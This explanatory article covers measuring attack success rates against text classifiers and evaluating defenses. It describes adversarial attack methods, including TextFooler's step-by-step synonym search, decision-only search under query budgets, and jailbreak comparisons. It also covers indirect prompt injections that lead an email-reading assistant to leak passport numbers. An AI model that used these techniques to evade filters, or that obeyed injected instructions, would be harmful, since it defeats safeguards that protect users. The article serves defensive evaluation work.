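# Attack success rate for text classifiers, and whether a defense that halves it can be deployed

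## Text classifiers, the attacks on them and the basic rate

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of texts that it labels correctly at first but mislabels after an attacker alters them. Security researchers use the rate to describe how easily someone can get unwanted material past an automated filter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations of such attacks on spam filters to 2004, years before researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks.

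### From text to decision

Most classifiers produce a score for each label, and a separate rule turns the scores into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for beginners, uses the example of a spam filter whose score is the estimated probability that an email is spam. The filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. An operator who thinks losing a real email is worse than letting some spam through will want the higher threshold.

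*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compares the main methods now used to produce these scores. Where labeled examples exist, the standard choice is a model trained on them for that one task, often starting from a general-purpose language model such as BERT. Another option is to put the labels in a prompt and have a generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, write its answer. The newest option is a decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, introduced this format. In the automated systems that Rafe and Das study, the surrounding program accepts the top label if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person.

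The familiar security uses of text classifiers are filtering spam and phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Platforms also use classifiers to catch hate speech and misinformation. A newer use is checking a chatbot's replies to customers before they are sent. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank whose chatbot answers routine questions about balances and credit cards. The bank could be liable if a reply amounted to financial advice, so a classifier checks each reply and blocks any that does. Other classifiers look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an AI system reads to try to make the system act for the attacker.

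In most of these uses, unlike sorting news stories by topic, somebody benefits from a wrong answer. The bank's filter is a partial exception because the chatbot isn't designed to break the rules, though a customer might try to steer it into doing so.

### Errors, and errors made on purpose

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it flags, such as a real email sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that it labels correctly, counting both kinds of error together.

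Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small language model to detect spam in text messages and tested it on 558 messages it had not seen. With no attack, it labeled 551 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.75 percent. The seven errors were two false positives among the 487 harmless messages (0.4 percent) and five false negatives among the 71 spam messages (7 percent). Because most of the messages were harmless, the overall accuracy hides the higher error rate on spam.

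An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong although the correct label has not changed. The alteration can be tiny. When Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, looked through successful attacks on a news classifier, they found that inserting the word "online" repeatedly turned business stories into technology stories. To illustrate, take a pair of sentences like this:

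- "The chain raised its sales forecast for the year." Label: business.
- "The chain raised its online sales forecast for the year." Label: technology.

The second sentence is a little narrower than the first, but any reader would still label both as business, so the flip is an error. A spammer would gain nothing by rewriting an advertisement as a polite thank-you note, and the filter would be right to let it through.

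An attacker only needs to push a spam score below the classifier's threshold, even if the score stays high. With a threshold of 0.95, an edit that lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.94 is enough. So an operator who raises the threshold to protect real email also reduces how much a spammer has to lower the score.

### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find such an edit depends a lot on what the attacker can observe.

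A white-box attacker, who can see the model's internals, is in the strongest position. The attacker can use them to calculate roughly how far each possible word change would move the score, and then try only the most promising changes. Few outsiders have this access, but Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could work out which words most often flip the classifier's decision and pass the list to people without access.

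An attacker who can't see a classifier's internals may still see its scores, for instance through a paid service that returns them. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, uses these scores to choose its edits. According to *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025), the program removes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how far the score of the correct label falls. It then swaps in words of similar meaning, starting at the top of the ranking, until the label changes. After each swap, the attacker can see from the score whether the edit helped.

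An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions, not its scores, has much less information. A spammer, for example, might open an account with the mail provider, send drafts to it and check which folder they land in. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, call this setting the most restrictive and also the most realistic. Their attack hides random words in copies of the text to find a small group of words that mostly keeps the label the same as long as those words stay. It then replaces words in that group with synonyms. They compared it with rival methods under a limit of 100 queries to the classifier per text. According to NIST, recent methods for attackers without inside knowledge typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the scores therefore slows the search but doesn't prevent it.

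An attacker can also attack with few or no queries to the target by building a substitute classifier, finding edits that fool it, and using them on the real one. NIST mentions researchers who used such a substitute to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker. A filter that resists someone who sees only its decisions may still fail badly against someone who sees its scores.

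### The basic rate

In its basic form the rate is a simple fraction:

**ASR = successful attacks / inputs classified correctly before the attack**

The denominator leaves out the inputs that the classifier already got wrong, because an attacker has no work to do there. (Researchers don't all divide by the same number, which causes trouble when people compare results.)

The rate leads directly to a second figure, after-attack accuracy: the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly once the attack has run. Suppose there are N test inputs and the clean accuracy is A. The classifier then gets A × N inputs right, and those are the ones under attack. The attack turns a share of them, equal to the ASR, into errors, so A × N × (1 − ASR) remain correct. Dividing by N gives:

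**After-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)**

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the same identity for image classifiers. The identity holds for any kind of input, provided that inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack still count as wrong afterwards.

This example assumes 1,000 messages and a filter with a clean accuracy of 95 percent. It uses the attack success rates that Chandler reports, which are 33.7 percent with a defense from MIT that retrains a classifier on one-word changes and 66 percent with competing methods.

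| | ASR 66% | ASR 33.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 950 |
| Turned into errors by the attack | 627 | 320 |
| Still correct after the attack | 323 | 630 |
| After-attack accuracy | 32.3% | 63.0% |

The 95 percent is a round number chosen for the example, but the same arithmetic works on a real log. Gidatkar and colleagues ran TextFooler against a BERT model on 100 snippets from film reviews. The model misclassified 52 of them before any attack, so the program skipped those. Of the remaining 48, it flipped 45 and failed on 3. That gives an ASR of 45/48, or 93.75 percent, and an after-attack accuracy of 0.48 × 0.0625, or 3 percent, which matches the log. I would not conclude anything else from this result, because 48 percent accuracy on a two-way task is no better than chance.

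Anyone who has the two accuracies can rearrange the identity to recover the attack success rate as 1 − (after-attack accuracy / clean accuracy). *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) defines all three figures. If the figures in a report don't satisfy the identity, a reader has good reason to ask which denominator was used for the rate.

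After-attack accuracy measures how a classifier performs when someone attacks every message. In real mail, spammers disguise their messages but ordinary senders don't, so a mail service's overall accuracy might barely change under attack. Almost all of the errors would be spam that the filter let through.

### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

A filter with 99 percent accuracy can still be easy to fool, because clean accuracy and attack success measure different things. Testers measure accuracy by counting the mistakes on a sample of texts, and the result is a fair forecast for future texts that arrive in the same way. An attacker searches for mistakes instead, and needs to find only one.

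A classifier can have a low average error and a high attack success rate on the same texts. A message of 20 words, with 10 acceptable substitutes for each word, has 200 variants that differ from it by one word. If the classifier mislabeled 2 of the 200 variants for every such message, its average error on the variants would be 1 percent. An attacker who tried all 200 would find an error every time, so the attack success rate would be 100 percent. Changing several words at once gives the attacker vastly more variants to search.

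Measured gaps can be nearly this wide. Xu and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to detect hate speech and got a clean accuracy of 94.5 percent. Their one-word attack succeeded on 92.1 percent of the texts the classifier had labeled correctly, so the formula gives an after-attack accuracy of about 7.5 percent.

Newer systems have the same problem. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev scored between 95 and 99 percent on several standard tests, including SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many attack methods against the same version of Jev on 50 SST-2 sentences. When Jev had to choose between the listed labels, at least one method changed its answer on 93.9 percent of the sentences Jev had originally got right. Some edits may also have changed the correct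 answer, so Lan and colleagues had two other language models label the edited sentences independently. The rate was 73.5 percent when counting only edits for which both models still gave the original label. With the same check, the rate was 64.6 percent for text-message spam and 77.3 percent for prompt-injection detection.

Lan and colleagues then tried the same edits on five other decision models and got much lower checked rates, between 10.2 and 43.9 percent on the spam messages. The search had used only Jev's scores to tune the edits, so the lower rates are not good evidence that the other models are safer. An attacker who searched against one of them directly would probably succeed more often.

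Some models give different answers when they get the same request twice, so some flips could be random variation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *JevAdvBench* by sending Jev identical requests again, and 0.17 percent of its correct decisions changed. Their attacks, limited to edits that a review had found to preserve the right answer, flipped 46.3 percent, so random variation explains almost none of the flips.

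Hummel and colleagues tested their spam filter without searching for edits that would fool it. They took a handful of spam messages and applied edits chosen in advance: "netw0rk" for "network", some stray spaces, and "Thanks for your time." at the end. None of the spam that the filter had caught got through, and one message that it had missed became detectable. A careless tester could have reported an attack success rate of zero without saying that it applied only to those few edits. Hummel and colleagues don't make that mistake, and they warn against inferring robustness from clean accuracy.

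The attack success rate is therefore a better guide than accuracy for anyone who expects attackers, but it isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a defense. The retrained filter in the table correctly labels almost twice as many attacked messages as the original, which is a real gain if the measurement is sound. An attacker still succeeds on about one message in three, though, and may be able to retry the ones that failed. Whether the halved rate justifies deploying the retrained filter depends on how the testers calculated the rate, whether a search aimed at the new version would bring the old rate back, how many attempts an attacker gets, and how much harm a single miss does.

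## Defining the rate before measuring it

The basic formula leaves the tester to decide whose errors count, which texts go in the denominator, what the attacker may change, how often the attacker may query the classifier, and how to score a text that the attacker tried several times. Any of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points. Testers should write them down before running anything, because afterwards they'll be tempted to pick whichever version favors their own defense or attack. A full statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources is called a threat model.

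### Whose errors count

A spammer wants the classifier to label spam as real mail, and gains little when it labels real mail as spam. A test that counts every flipped label counts both errors together.

Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, count only one direction. They train detectors of machine-written text, and their attacker rewrites such text so that it passes as human. Nobody in their threat model disguises human writing as a machine's, so human texts stay out of the rate:

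**One-class ASR = machine-written texts turned into errors / machine-written texts labeled correctly before the attack**

The same definition suits a spam filter. Hummel and colleagues' filter correctly labeled 66 spam messages and 485 harmless ones. Suppose an attack on all 551 got 33 of the spam messages past the filter and flipped none of the harmless ones. The one-class rate would be 33/66, or 50 percent, which is the figure anyone worried about spam needs. A rate that counted flips in both classes would be 33/551, or 6 percent, mainly because the test set contains so much harmless mail.

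When a classifier can give more than two answers, the tester also has to say whether an attack succeeds by causing any error or only the one the attacker wanted. Lan and colleagues added instructions to their test inputs telling the model to choose a particular wrong answer. They report a flip rate, which counts any error, and a target rate, which counts only the requested one. When Jev rated a robot arm's performance on a scale, the instructions made 70.6 percent of its correct ratings wrong but never produced the requested rating.

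### What goes in the denominator

Most definitions divide by the number of inputs the classifier got right before the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing image classifiers, gives a formula that divides by all inputs and counts every wrong answer after the attack. In the previous section's example, the retrained filter got 950 of 1,000 messages right before the attack, which flipped 320 of them. The usual definition gives 320/950, or 33.7 percent. The paper's formula also counts the 50 original mistakes, which gives 370/1,000, or 37 percent. The gap widens as clean accuracy falls. A filter with 70 percent clean accuracy would score 30 percent on this formula even if the attack never worked.

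Another shortcut is to estimate the rate from the fall in accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for image attacks where only the altered images were available, using similar clean images in place of the originals. Across 684 combinations of model and attack, the estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average. Altering an image sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which raises the accuracy after the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only the inputs the classifier got right.

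Even the standard denominator complicates comparisons between classifiers, because each has its own set of correct answers. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, which used 141 altered texts, Jev had classified the original correctly for 138 (97.9 percent) and a rival called Bosun for 95 (67.4 percent). Each classifier's attack success rate is calculated only from the texts it originally got right.

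This can make a useless defense look slightly effective. In the example, the attack fooled the original filter on 627 of 950 messages, or 66 percent. Suppose retraining only made the filter mislabel 50 of those 627 before any attack. The rate would fall to 577/900, or 64.1 percent, although the filter would still classify only the same 323 messages correctly under attack. After-attack accuracy would stay at 32.3 percent, showing no improvement. A tester can report it next to the attack success rate, or calculate both rates only on the texts that both versions classified correctly before the attack.

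Leaving out weak classifiers can also distort a comparison. Duan and colleagues give no rate for detectors with a clean accuracy of 75 percent or less, on the ground that the rate tells a reader little when a detector is close to guessing. That is sensible, but it skews one of their averages. They trained each detector on 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples. On a test collection called RAID, an ordinary detector missed the cutoff at the two smallest sizes, so its average rate of 36.96 percent covers only the two largest. A stripped-down version of their own method passed at all four sizes and averaged 56.39 percent, which makes it look far worse. On the two sizes where both have a rate, it averaged 34.47 percent and was slightly better. (Their full method beat both.)

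### What the attacker may change and spend

A filter's attack success rate for one-word changes measures something different from its rate for unlimited rewriting. Cinà and colleagues point out that the rate is very sensitive to the permitted size of the change, and that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another. Some researchers therefore plot accuracy against the limit instead of reporting it at a single limit. For text, the limit might be a number of words or characters.

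The rate also depends on where the attacker can write. Lan and colleagues added their instructions either to the text being judged or to the operator's question to the model. With the model OpenJEV, at least one instruction changed the answer on 67.2 percent of inputs when added to the text and 78 percent when added to the question. Jev was more vulnerable to instructions in the text, at 46.3 percent compared with 32.7 percent for the question. An outside spammer controls only the message, so the figures for the question are relevant only if the attacker can also edit the operator's prompt.

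The attack success rate also depends on the query budget, the number of times the attacker may query the classifier while searching. Lan and colleagues ran two attacks that alter characters, Charmer and DeepWordBug. On text-message spam, Charmer changed Jev's answer in 83.5 percent of cases and DeepWordBug in 14.4 percent, before any check that the edits had preserved the correct answer. Across four datasets, Charmer used an average of 5,756 queries per text and DeepWordBug used 115. Lan and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't hold the budget equal. An operator who blocks an account after 1,000 queries would want the success rate at 1,000 queries, which neither reported rate provides.

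Naming the attack isn't enough to define the rate. Cinà and colleagues scored image attacks by how close each came to the best known result. The APGD attack scored 90.9 percent in one software library and 26 percent in another.

### Several tries on one text

Lan and colleagues define two rates for the case where the attacker produces several altered versions of each text:

**Rate per text = texts with at least one successful version / texts attacked**

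**Rate per version = successful versions / versions tried**

The rate per text and the rate per version both cover only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If each text has k versions, the rate per text is an any-of-k rate, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. The rate per version is closer to a one-attempt rate, the chance that a single try succeeds.

Here is an invented log of five spam messages. The filter caught all five in their original form, and the tester made four altered versions of each.

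| Message | Misspelling | Synonym | Paraphrase | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | caught | caught | caught |
| 2 | caught | passed | caught | caught |
| 3 | caught | passed | caught | caught |
| 4 | caught | caught | passed | caught |
| 5 | caught | caught | caught | caught |

Four of the five messages got through in at least one version, so the rate per text is 80 percent. Four of the 20 versions got through, so the rate per version is 20 percent. A third rate covers only the most successful kind of edit, here synonyms, which worked on two of the five messages, or 40 percent. That rate is probably a little too high, because the tester chose synonyms after seeing the results, and they may do worse on new messages.

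Which rate applies depends on the spammer. A spammer who can send all four versions has an 80 percent success rate, while one who can send only one version and doesn't know which edit works best has a 20 percent success rate.

Another weakness of the rate per version is that it gives more weight to texts with more versions. If the tester made 16 more versions of message 5 and the filter caught them all, the rate per version would drop to 4/36, or 11 percent, while the rate per text would stay at 80 percent. A tester could therefore make a filter look safer by adding many weak edits.

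The same spread appears in real results. Lan and colleagues used four wordings for their added instructions: a direct order, a request to double-check, a bracketed note, and the wanted answer repeated several times. Each wording alone succeeded against Jev on between 15.2 and 31.6 percent of inputs when placed in the text being judged. The rate is the 46.3 percent above if an input counts as a success when any of the four wordings worked, and 54.4 percent if attempts in both positions are counted.

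Lan and colleagues count versions but not the queries used to find them, so a version that took Charmer thousands of queries to find still counts as one try. A report needs to give both the number of versions and the number of queries.

The choice also changes how large an improvement looks. Duan and colleagues tested their detector against four attacks and compared it with the best rival in each setting. The attack success rate with their detector was 3.66 percentage points lower than with the best rival when averaged over the four attacks, and 8.20 points lower when only the most successful attack in each setting was counted. The second comparison fits an attacker who knows which method works best, and in this case it makes the defense look better.

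### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of a probability of success, much as an opinion poll estimates support across an electorate. The threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, what population of targets the test samples, and what conditions the attacker works under. The definition also includes the rule for combining tries. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if each rate measures its own probability accurately.

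If two attack success rates are defined differently, a larger sample doesn't make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate of patients on a new treatment with the three-year rate of patients on the old one. Adding patients wouldn't help, because the two rates measure survival over different periods.

Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with a request that it should refuse. In one case, researchers compared their own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a chatbot picks its words, with an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The reported success rates were 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the established one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request, 8 from each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring program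 rated highest. The established method searched for 500 steps and then got one response. With 392 tries, a request that works only one time in a hundred would succeed at least once about 98 percent of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two rates don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the established method as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

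To measure what repetition achieves by itself, they also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries, reported 88 percent for the best method on Llama 2. The two studies judged success with different systems, so the five-point gap is not reliable. Still, most of the 88 percent may be due to repeated tries rather than the jailbreak method.

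The arithmetic carries over to text classifiers because it involves only the number of tries and whether each one worked. A try can be a chatbot's response or a misspelled advertisement. The baseline changes, though, because a chatbot with the randomness turned up gives a new response each time, while a classifier usually gives the same text the same label. A spammer therefore gains little by resending an unaltered message.

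Lan and colleagues sent Jev each unaltered request eight times. On text-message spam, 2.1 percent of the cases produced at least one error, compared with 83.5 percent for all their attacks combined. Four paraphrases written without feedback from Jev reached 5.2 percent. On reports of security incidents, the eight repeats produced at least one error in 10 percent of cases (3 of 30). The attacks also reached 10 percent on these reports once Lan and colleagues had excluded successes that might have changed the right answer, so the remaining errors may reflect only Jev's ordinary variation between runs.

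Comparing rates across different kinds of text is also risky because one collection may contain more borderline texts than another. In Lan and colleagues' tests, Jev's checked rate was higher on prompt-injection detection than on text-message spam, but this doesn't show that injections are harder to detect reliably than spam. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about jailbreak tests that rank a chatbot's weaknesses by topic without any attempt to make the requests equally difficult.

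Evaluating a defense means comparing the same classifier with and without it, against the same attacker. The attacker should have the same budget in both cases and run a fresh search against each version, because altered texts found by searching against one model tend to work less well on another, as with the edits that Lan and colleagues tuned on Jev. Whoever judges the successes also has to be equally accurate for both versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judging errors can badly inflate success rates when an attack counts as successful if any of many samples succeeds.

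### Sampling error

Even a well-defined rate comes from a limited number of cases. Willison (2025) discussed an Anthropic announcement about a browser assistant. When the company tested the assistant against prompt injection, about 14 of 123 cases, or 11 percent, ended in a successful attack. Another 123 cases of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate.

The usual way to express this is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated samples. The textbook formula takes the measured rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. It works well with thousands of cases, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that it is overconfident with fewer. In their simulations with 100 cases, ranges that should have contained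 the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for pass-or-fail results. With s successes in n cases, the 95 percent version is approximately:

**Wilson interval = (s + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(s(n − s)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)**

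For 14 successes in 123 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 18 percent. The highest rate in that range is more than twice the lowest, which matters a lot when estimating expected losses. Some figures in the previous section are no more certain. Lan and colleagues' 64.6 percent on spam works out to 31 of 48 messages, with an interval of 50 to 77 percent.

Small samples can reveal a large effect. If testers attacked 100 texts with a defense and another 100 without it, and the rate fell from 66 to 33.7 percent, the textbook formula for a difference would put the true drop between 19 and 45 points. If the rate fell only from 14 to 10 percent, they would need about 500 texts in each group to rule out no improvement. Attacking the same texts with and without the defense, and comparing the results text by text, usually narrows the range.

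These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but several versions of one message aren't. Lan and colleagues' main test of text edits had 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 samples, so using 10,093 as n would make the range far too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped cases also fails when the test is small. The simplest remedy is to score each original text once and use the number of originals as n.

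#### Reading a zero

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on a later Anthropic model succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. The textbook formula fails here because when p is zero the range has no width, which would mean that 129 cases had proved the attack never works.

Surgeons have the same problem with complications that they haven't seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for them: after no events in n cases, with n above 30, the upper 95 percent limit is about 3/n. For 129 scenarios that is 2.3 percent. The reasoning is short. If the true rate were p, the chance of 129 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^129, and at 2.3 percent that chance is about 5 percent. A higher true rate would produce a clean sheet less than one time in twenty.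 (The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 2.9 percent, mainly because it allows for error in both directions.)

Finding no successes is good evidence that the rate is low, but not that it is zero. A tester would need about 300 cases without a success to put the upper limit below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1 percent. If many of the scenarios were variations on a few ideas, the true limit would be higher than the rule gives.

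The limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which cases the tester drew, but not for an attacker who tries something different. A weak attack run on 10,000 texts would give a very narrow interval around a rate that is far too low.

### What to report

A reader can use an attack success rate if the report states:

- what counted as a success, including the direction of the error
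- where the texts came from, and the classifier's clean accuracy on them
- the denominator
- what the attacker knew and could change
- which attack program and settings the testers used, and whether the search ran against the classifier being scored
- the query budget per text
- how many versions of each text the testers scored, how they combined the results, and what the same number of unguided tries achieves
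- how the testers checked that the successes were real
- the raw counts, with a confidence interval.

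## Choosing attacks strong enough to test the defense

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access and the same permitted changes could achieve, apart from sampling error and any successes the tester counted wrongly. If an attack succeeds on 34 percent of the texts in a test, a better search might also succeed on some of the other 66 percent.

One attack's success rate can be well below what a stronger attack would achieve against the same classifier. Liang and colleagues ran eight attacks against one BERT classifier, using the same film-review sentences and a limit of 100 queries per text. The success rates ranged from 17.8 to 30.6 percent.

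A weak attack also distorts the comparison between the defended and undefended classifier. It relies on a few kinds of edit, so a defense that blocks those will sharply lower the attack success rate even if many other edits still work. One simple precaution is to run several different attacks against both versions and count a text as broken if any of them succeeds.

### TextFooler step by step

Di Jin and colleagues released TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program from the first section, in 2019 and presented it at a conference in 2020. It is old by the standards of the field, but many later attacks follow the same plan. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film was a delightful surprise" a score of 0.97 for "positive", and the attacker wants the label "negative". (The scores here are invented.)

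1. **Rank the words by influence.** A word's influence is how far the score of the correct label falls when the program deletes it. Deleting "delightful" lowers the score to 0.71, so its influence is 0.26. For "surprise" it is 0.07 and for "film" 0.01. The program then drops common words such as "the" and "was" from the ranking.
2. **Propose synonyms.** For the top word, the program looks up the 50 nearest words in a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, with related words close together. Ordinary tables of this kind often put opposites side by side, because "good" and "bad" turn up in similar sentences. TextFooler uses a table adjusted to push opposites apart.
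3. **Filter by similarity.** The program discards substitutes that are a different part of speech. It then uses a separate model to compare the meaning of the edited text with the original, and discards any edit that scores below a set threshold.
4. **Substitute until the label flips.** The program sends each surviving edit to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

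In the example, "wonderful" scores 0.98, "charming" 0.93 and "pleasant" 0.62. None of them flips the label, so the program keeps "pleasant" and tries replacing "surprise" next. "Astonishment" scores 0.77 and "shock" scores 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. The result is "The film was a pleasant shock", which is a bit odd but still positive to a reader. The attack used 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the substitutes. A real run usually tries many more substitutes.

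TextFooler can miss a combination of words that would have worked, because it never goes back to change an earlier choice. It also doesn't misspell words, insert new ones (as the one-word attack on the news classifier did) or rephrase sentences. If it fails on a text, a different attack may still succeed. The similarity filter affects the result too. A stricter threshold rules out more edits, which lowers the attack success rate without any improvement in the classifier.

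### Searching with decisions alone

TextFooler needs the classifier's scores because it first ranks words by how much the scores change when each word is deleted. If the classifier returns only a label, deleting one word usually doesn't change the output, so this step produces no ranking.

Many attacks on classifiers that return only a label, without a score, start from a text altered so heavily that the classifier already gets it wrong. They then gradually restore it toward the original while keeping the wrong label. Liang and colleagues say that this wastes queries. Their PivotAttack starts from the original text and, in place of a score, uses the share of altered copies that keep the original label. In one film review, keeping the word "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but still fell short of the required level, which was 85 percent in their experiments.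 Keeping "character" as well raised the share above that level. The attack replaces these words with synonyms from the same kind of table that TextFooler uses.

Testing the copies takes queries, and PivotAttack may use up to 80 percent of its query budget to find the group of words. With 100 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 47.5 percent of short film reviews but only 9.7 percent of reviews from the website Yelp. The Yelp reviews average 133 words, so 100 queries are too few to delete each word once, let alone test synonyms. An operator who can hold every attacker to 100 queries can take some comfort from the 9.7 percent, but it is little guide to how BERT would cope with a longer search.

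### How a small budget flatters a defense

A small budget can distort a comparison between a defended classifier and an undefended one, because it lowers the attack success rate for both but can lower it much more for the defended one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured this effect on models that give each text a number instead of a label. Search engines use such models to rank passages by how well they match a query.

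The attacker in this test edited a passage irrelevant to the query until it ranked first. The edits were crude and consisted of inserting, deleting or swapping characters and repeating, removing or swapping words. At each step, the attacker's search made several variants of its best versions so far, scored them all and kept the highest-scoring ones. Tamber and colleagues ran a small and a large version of this search against an ordinary model and one they had retrained to resist these edits.

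| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Versions kept at each step | 8 | 16 |
| Variants made from each | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum steps | 128 | 512 |
| Most variants scored per passage | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| ASR, ordinary model | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| ASR, retrained model | 9.3% | 78.0% |
| Relative reduction | 87% | 22% |

A tester who ran only the small search would report that retraining removes nearly 90% of successful attacks, but under the large search it removes about 20%.

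The likely reason is that retraining made the attack slower but not impossible. In the large search, the attacker needed an average of 63 steps against the ordinary model and 263 against the retrained one, counting each failure as the full 512. A limit of 128 steps was therefore enough to beat the ordinary model on most passages, but it cut the search off too early against the retrained one. Tamber and colleagues report the number of steps alongside the success rate because the extra steps are a real benefit that a rate near 100 percent would hide.

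The retrained model also did badly against other kinds of edits. A search that swapped whole words, using the model's internals to choose them, succeeded on 100 percent of passages. A search that used swaps proposed by a language model, which requires no access to those internals, succeeded on 99.7 percent. So even the 78 percent applies only to the kind of edit the model had trained on.

These figures don't apply directly to a spam filter, because the attacker was trying to move a passage to the top of a ranking rather than push a score below a threshold, and could turn much of the passage into gibberish. The same bias should still affect spam filter tests, because any defense that slows a search will look better when the tester stops the search early.

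To check whether an attack is strong enough, the tester can raise its budget in stages against both the defended and undefended classifiers and plot the success rate at each stage. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget, the test has not reached the limit. A low rate on the undefended classifier also suggests that the attack is too weak. The small search failed on 28 percent of passages even with no defense in place, while the large one broke nearly all of them.

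### Edits chosen in advance

The weakest kind of test involves no search. For example, Hummel and colleagues tried preset edits on their spam filter, and no additional spam got through. They describe this as a controlled robustness check, not an automated attack.

The same paper shows how much the search matters with a test on images. Hummel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize handwritten digits, with a clean accuracy of 98.6 percent, and ran two attacks on it under the same limit on how far any pixel could change. One attack calculated the most damaging direction for each pixel and changed all the pixels in a single step, which reduced accuracy to 60.2 percent. The other took 20 small steps, recalculating the directions each time, and reduced accuracy to 32.5 percent. By the identity in the first section, the attack success rates were roughly 39 and 67 percent.

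Hummel and colleagues attacked the image classifier using a search with full access to its internals, but attacked the spam filter using edits that nobody had tuned to it. Because the attacks differed as well as the data, the experiments don't support their conclusion that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the data are images or text. The spam filter might be just as easy to fool under a proper search. A tester who has only a preset list of edits can check whether a filter handles common misspellings, but should not report the result as evidence that the filter resists attackers.

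They also tried a simple defense for the images, reducing them to 16 shades of gray. Accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 32.5 to 46.6 percent. But they had made the altered images by attacking the undefended classifier, and they didn't search for new ones with the defense in place. They present the result only as an illustration and warn that such gains often disappear under stronger tests.

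### Attacks that take the defense into account

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense. Reusing old adversarial examples is much easier, but any change to the classifier, even one that adds no protection, will make some of them fail. A real attacker whose messages stopped getting through would look for new ones.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's tests of Gemini as an assistant that can read a user's email and calendar. The attacker hides instructions in an email or a meeting invitation, and succeeds if Gemini passes on private information such as a passport number. Google used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, retraining the model on attacks paired with the correct response.

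Shi and colleagues first gave Gemini 2.5 a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92 percent on the older model and 18 percent on the newer one. They then ran three attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5. These are the results for the calendar, which Google had left out of the adversarial training:

| Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
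|---|---|---|
| TAP (a language model writes and revises the message) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (also writes ordinary language) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
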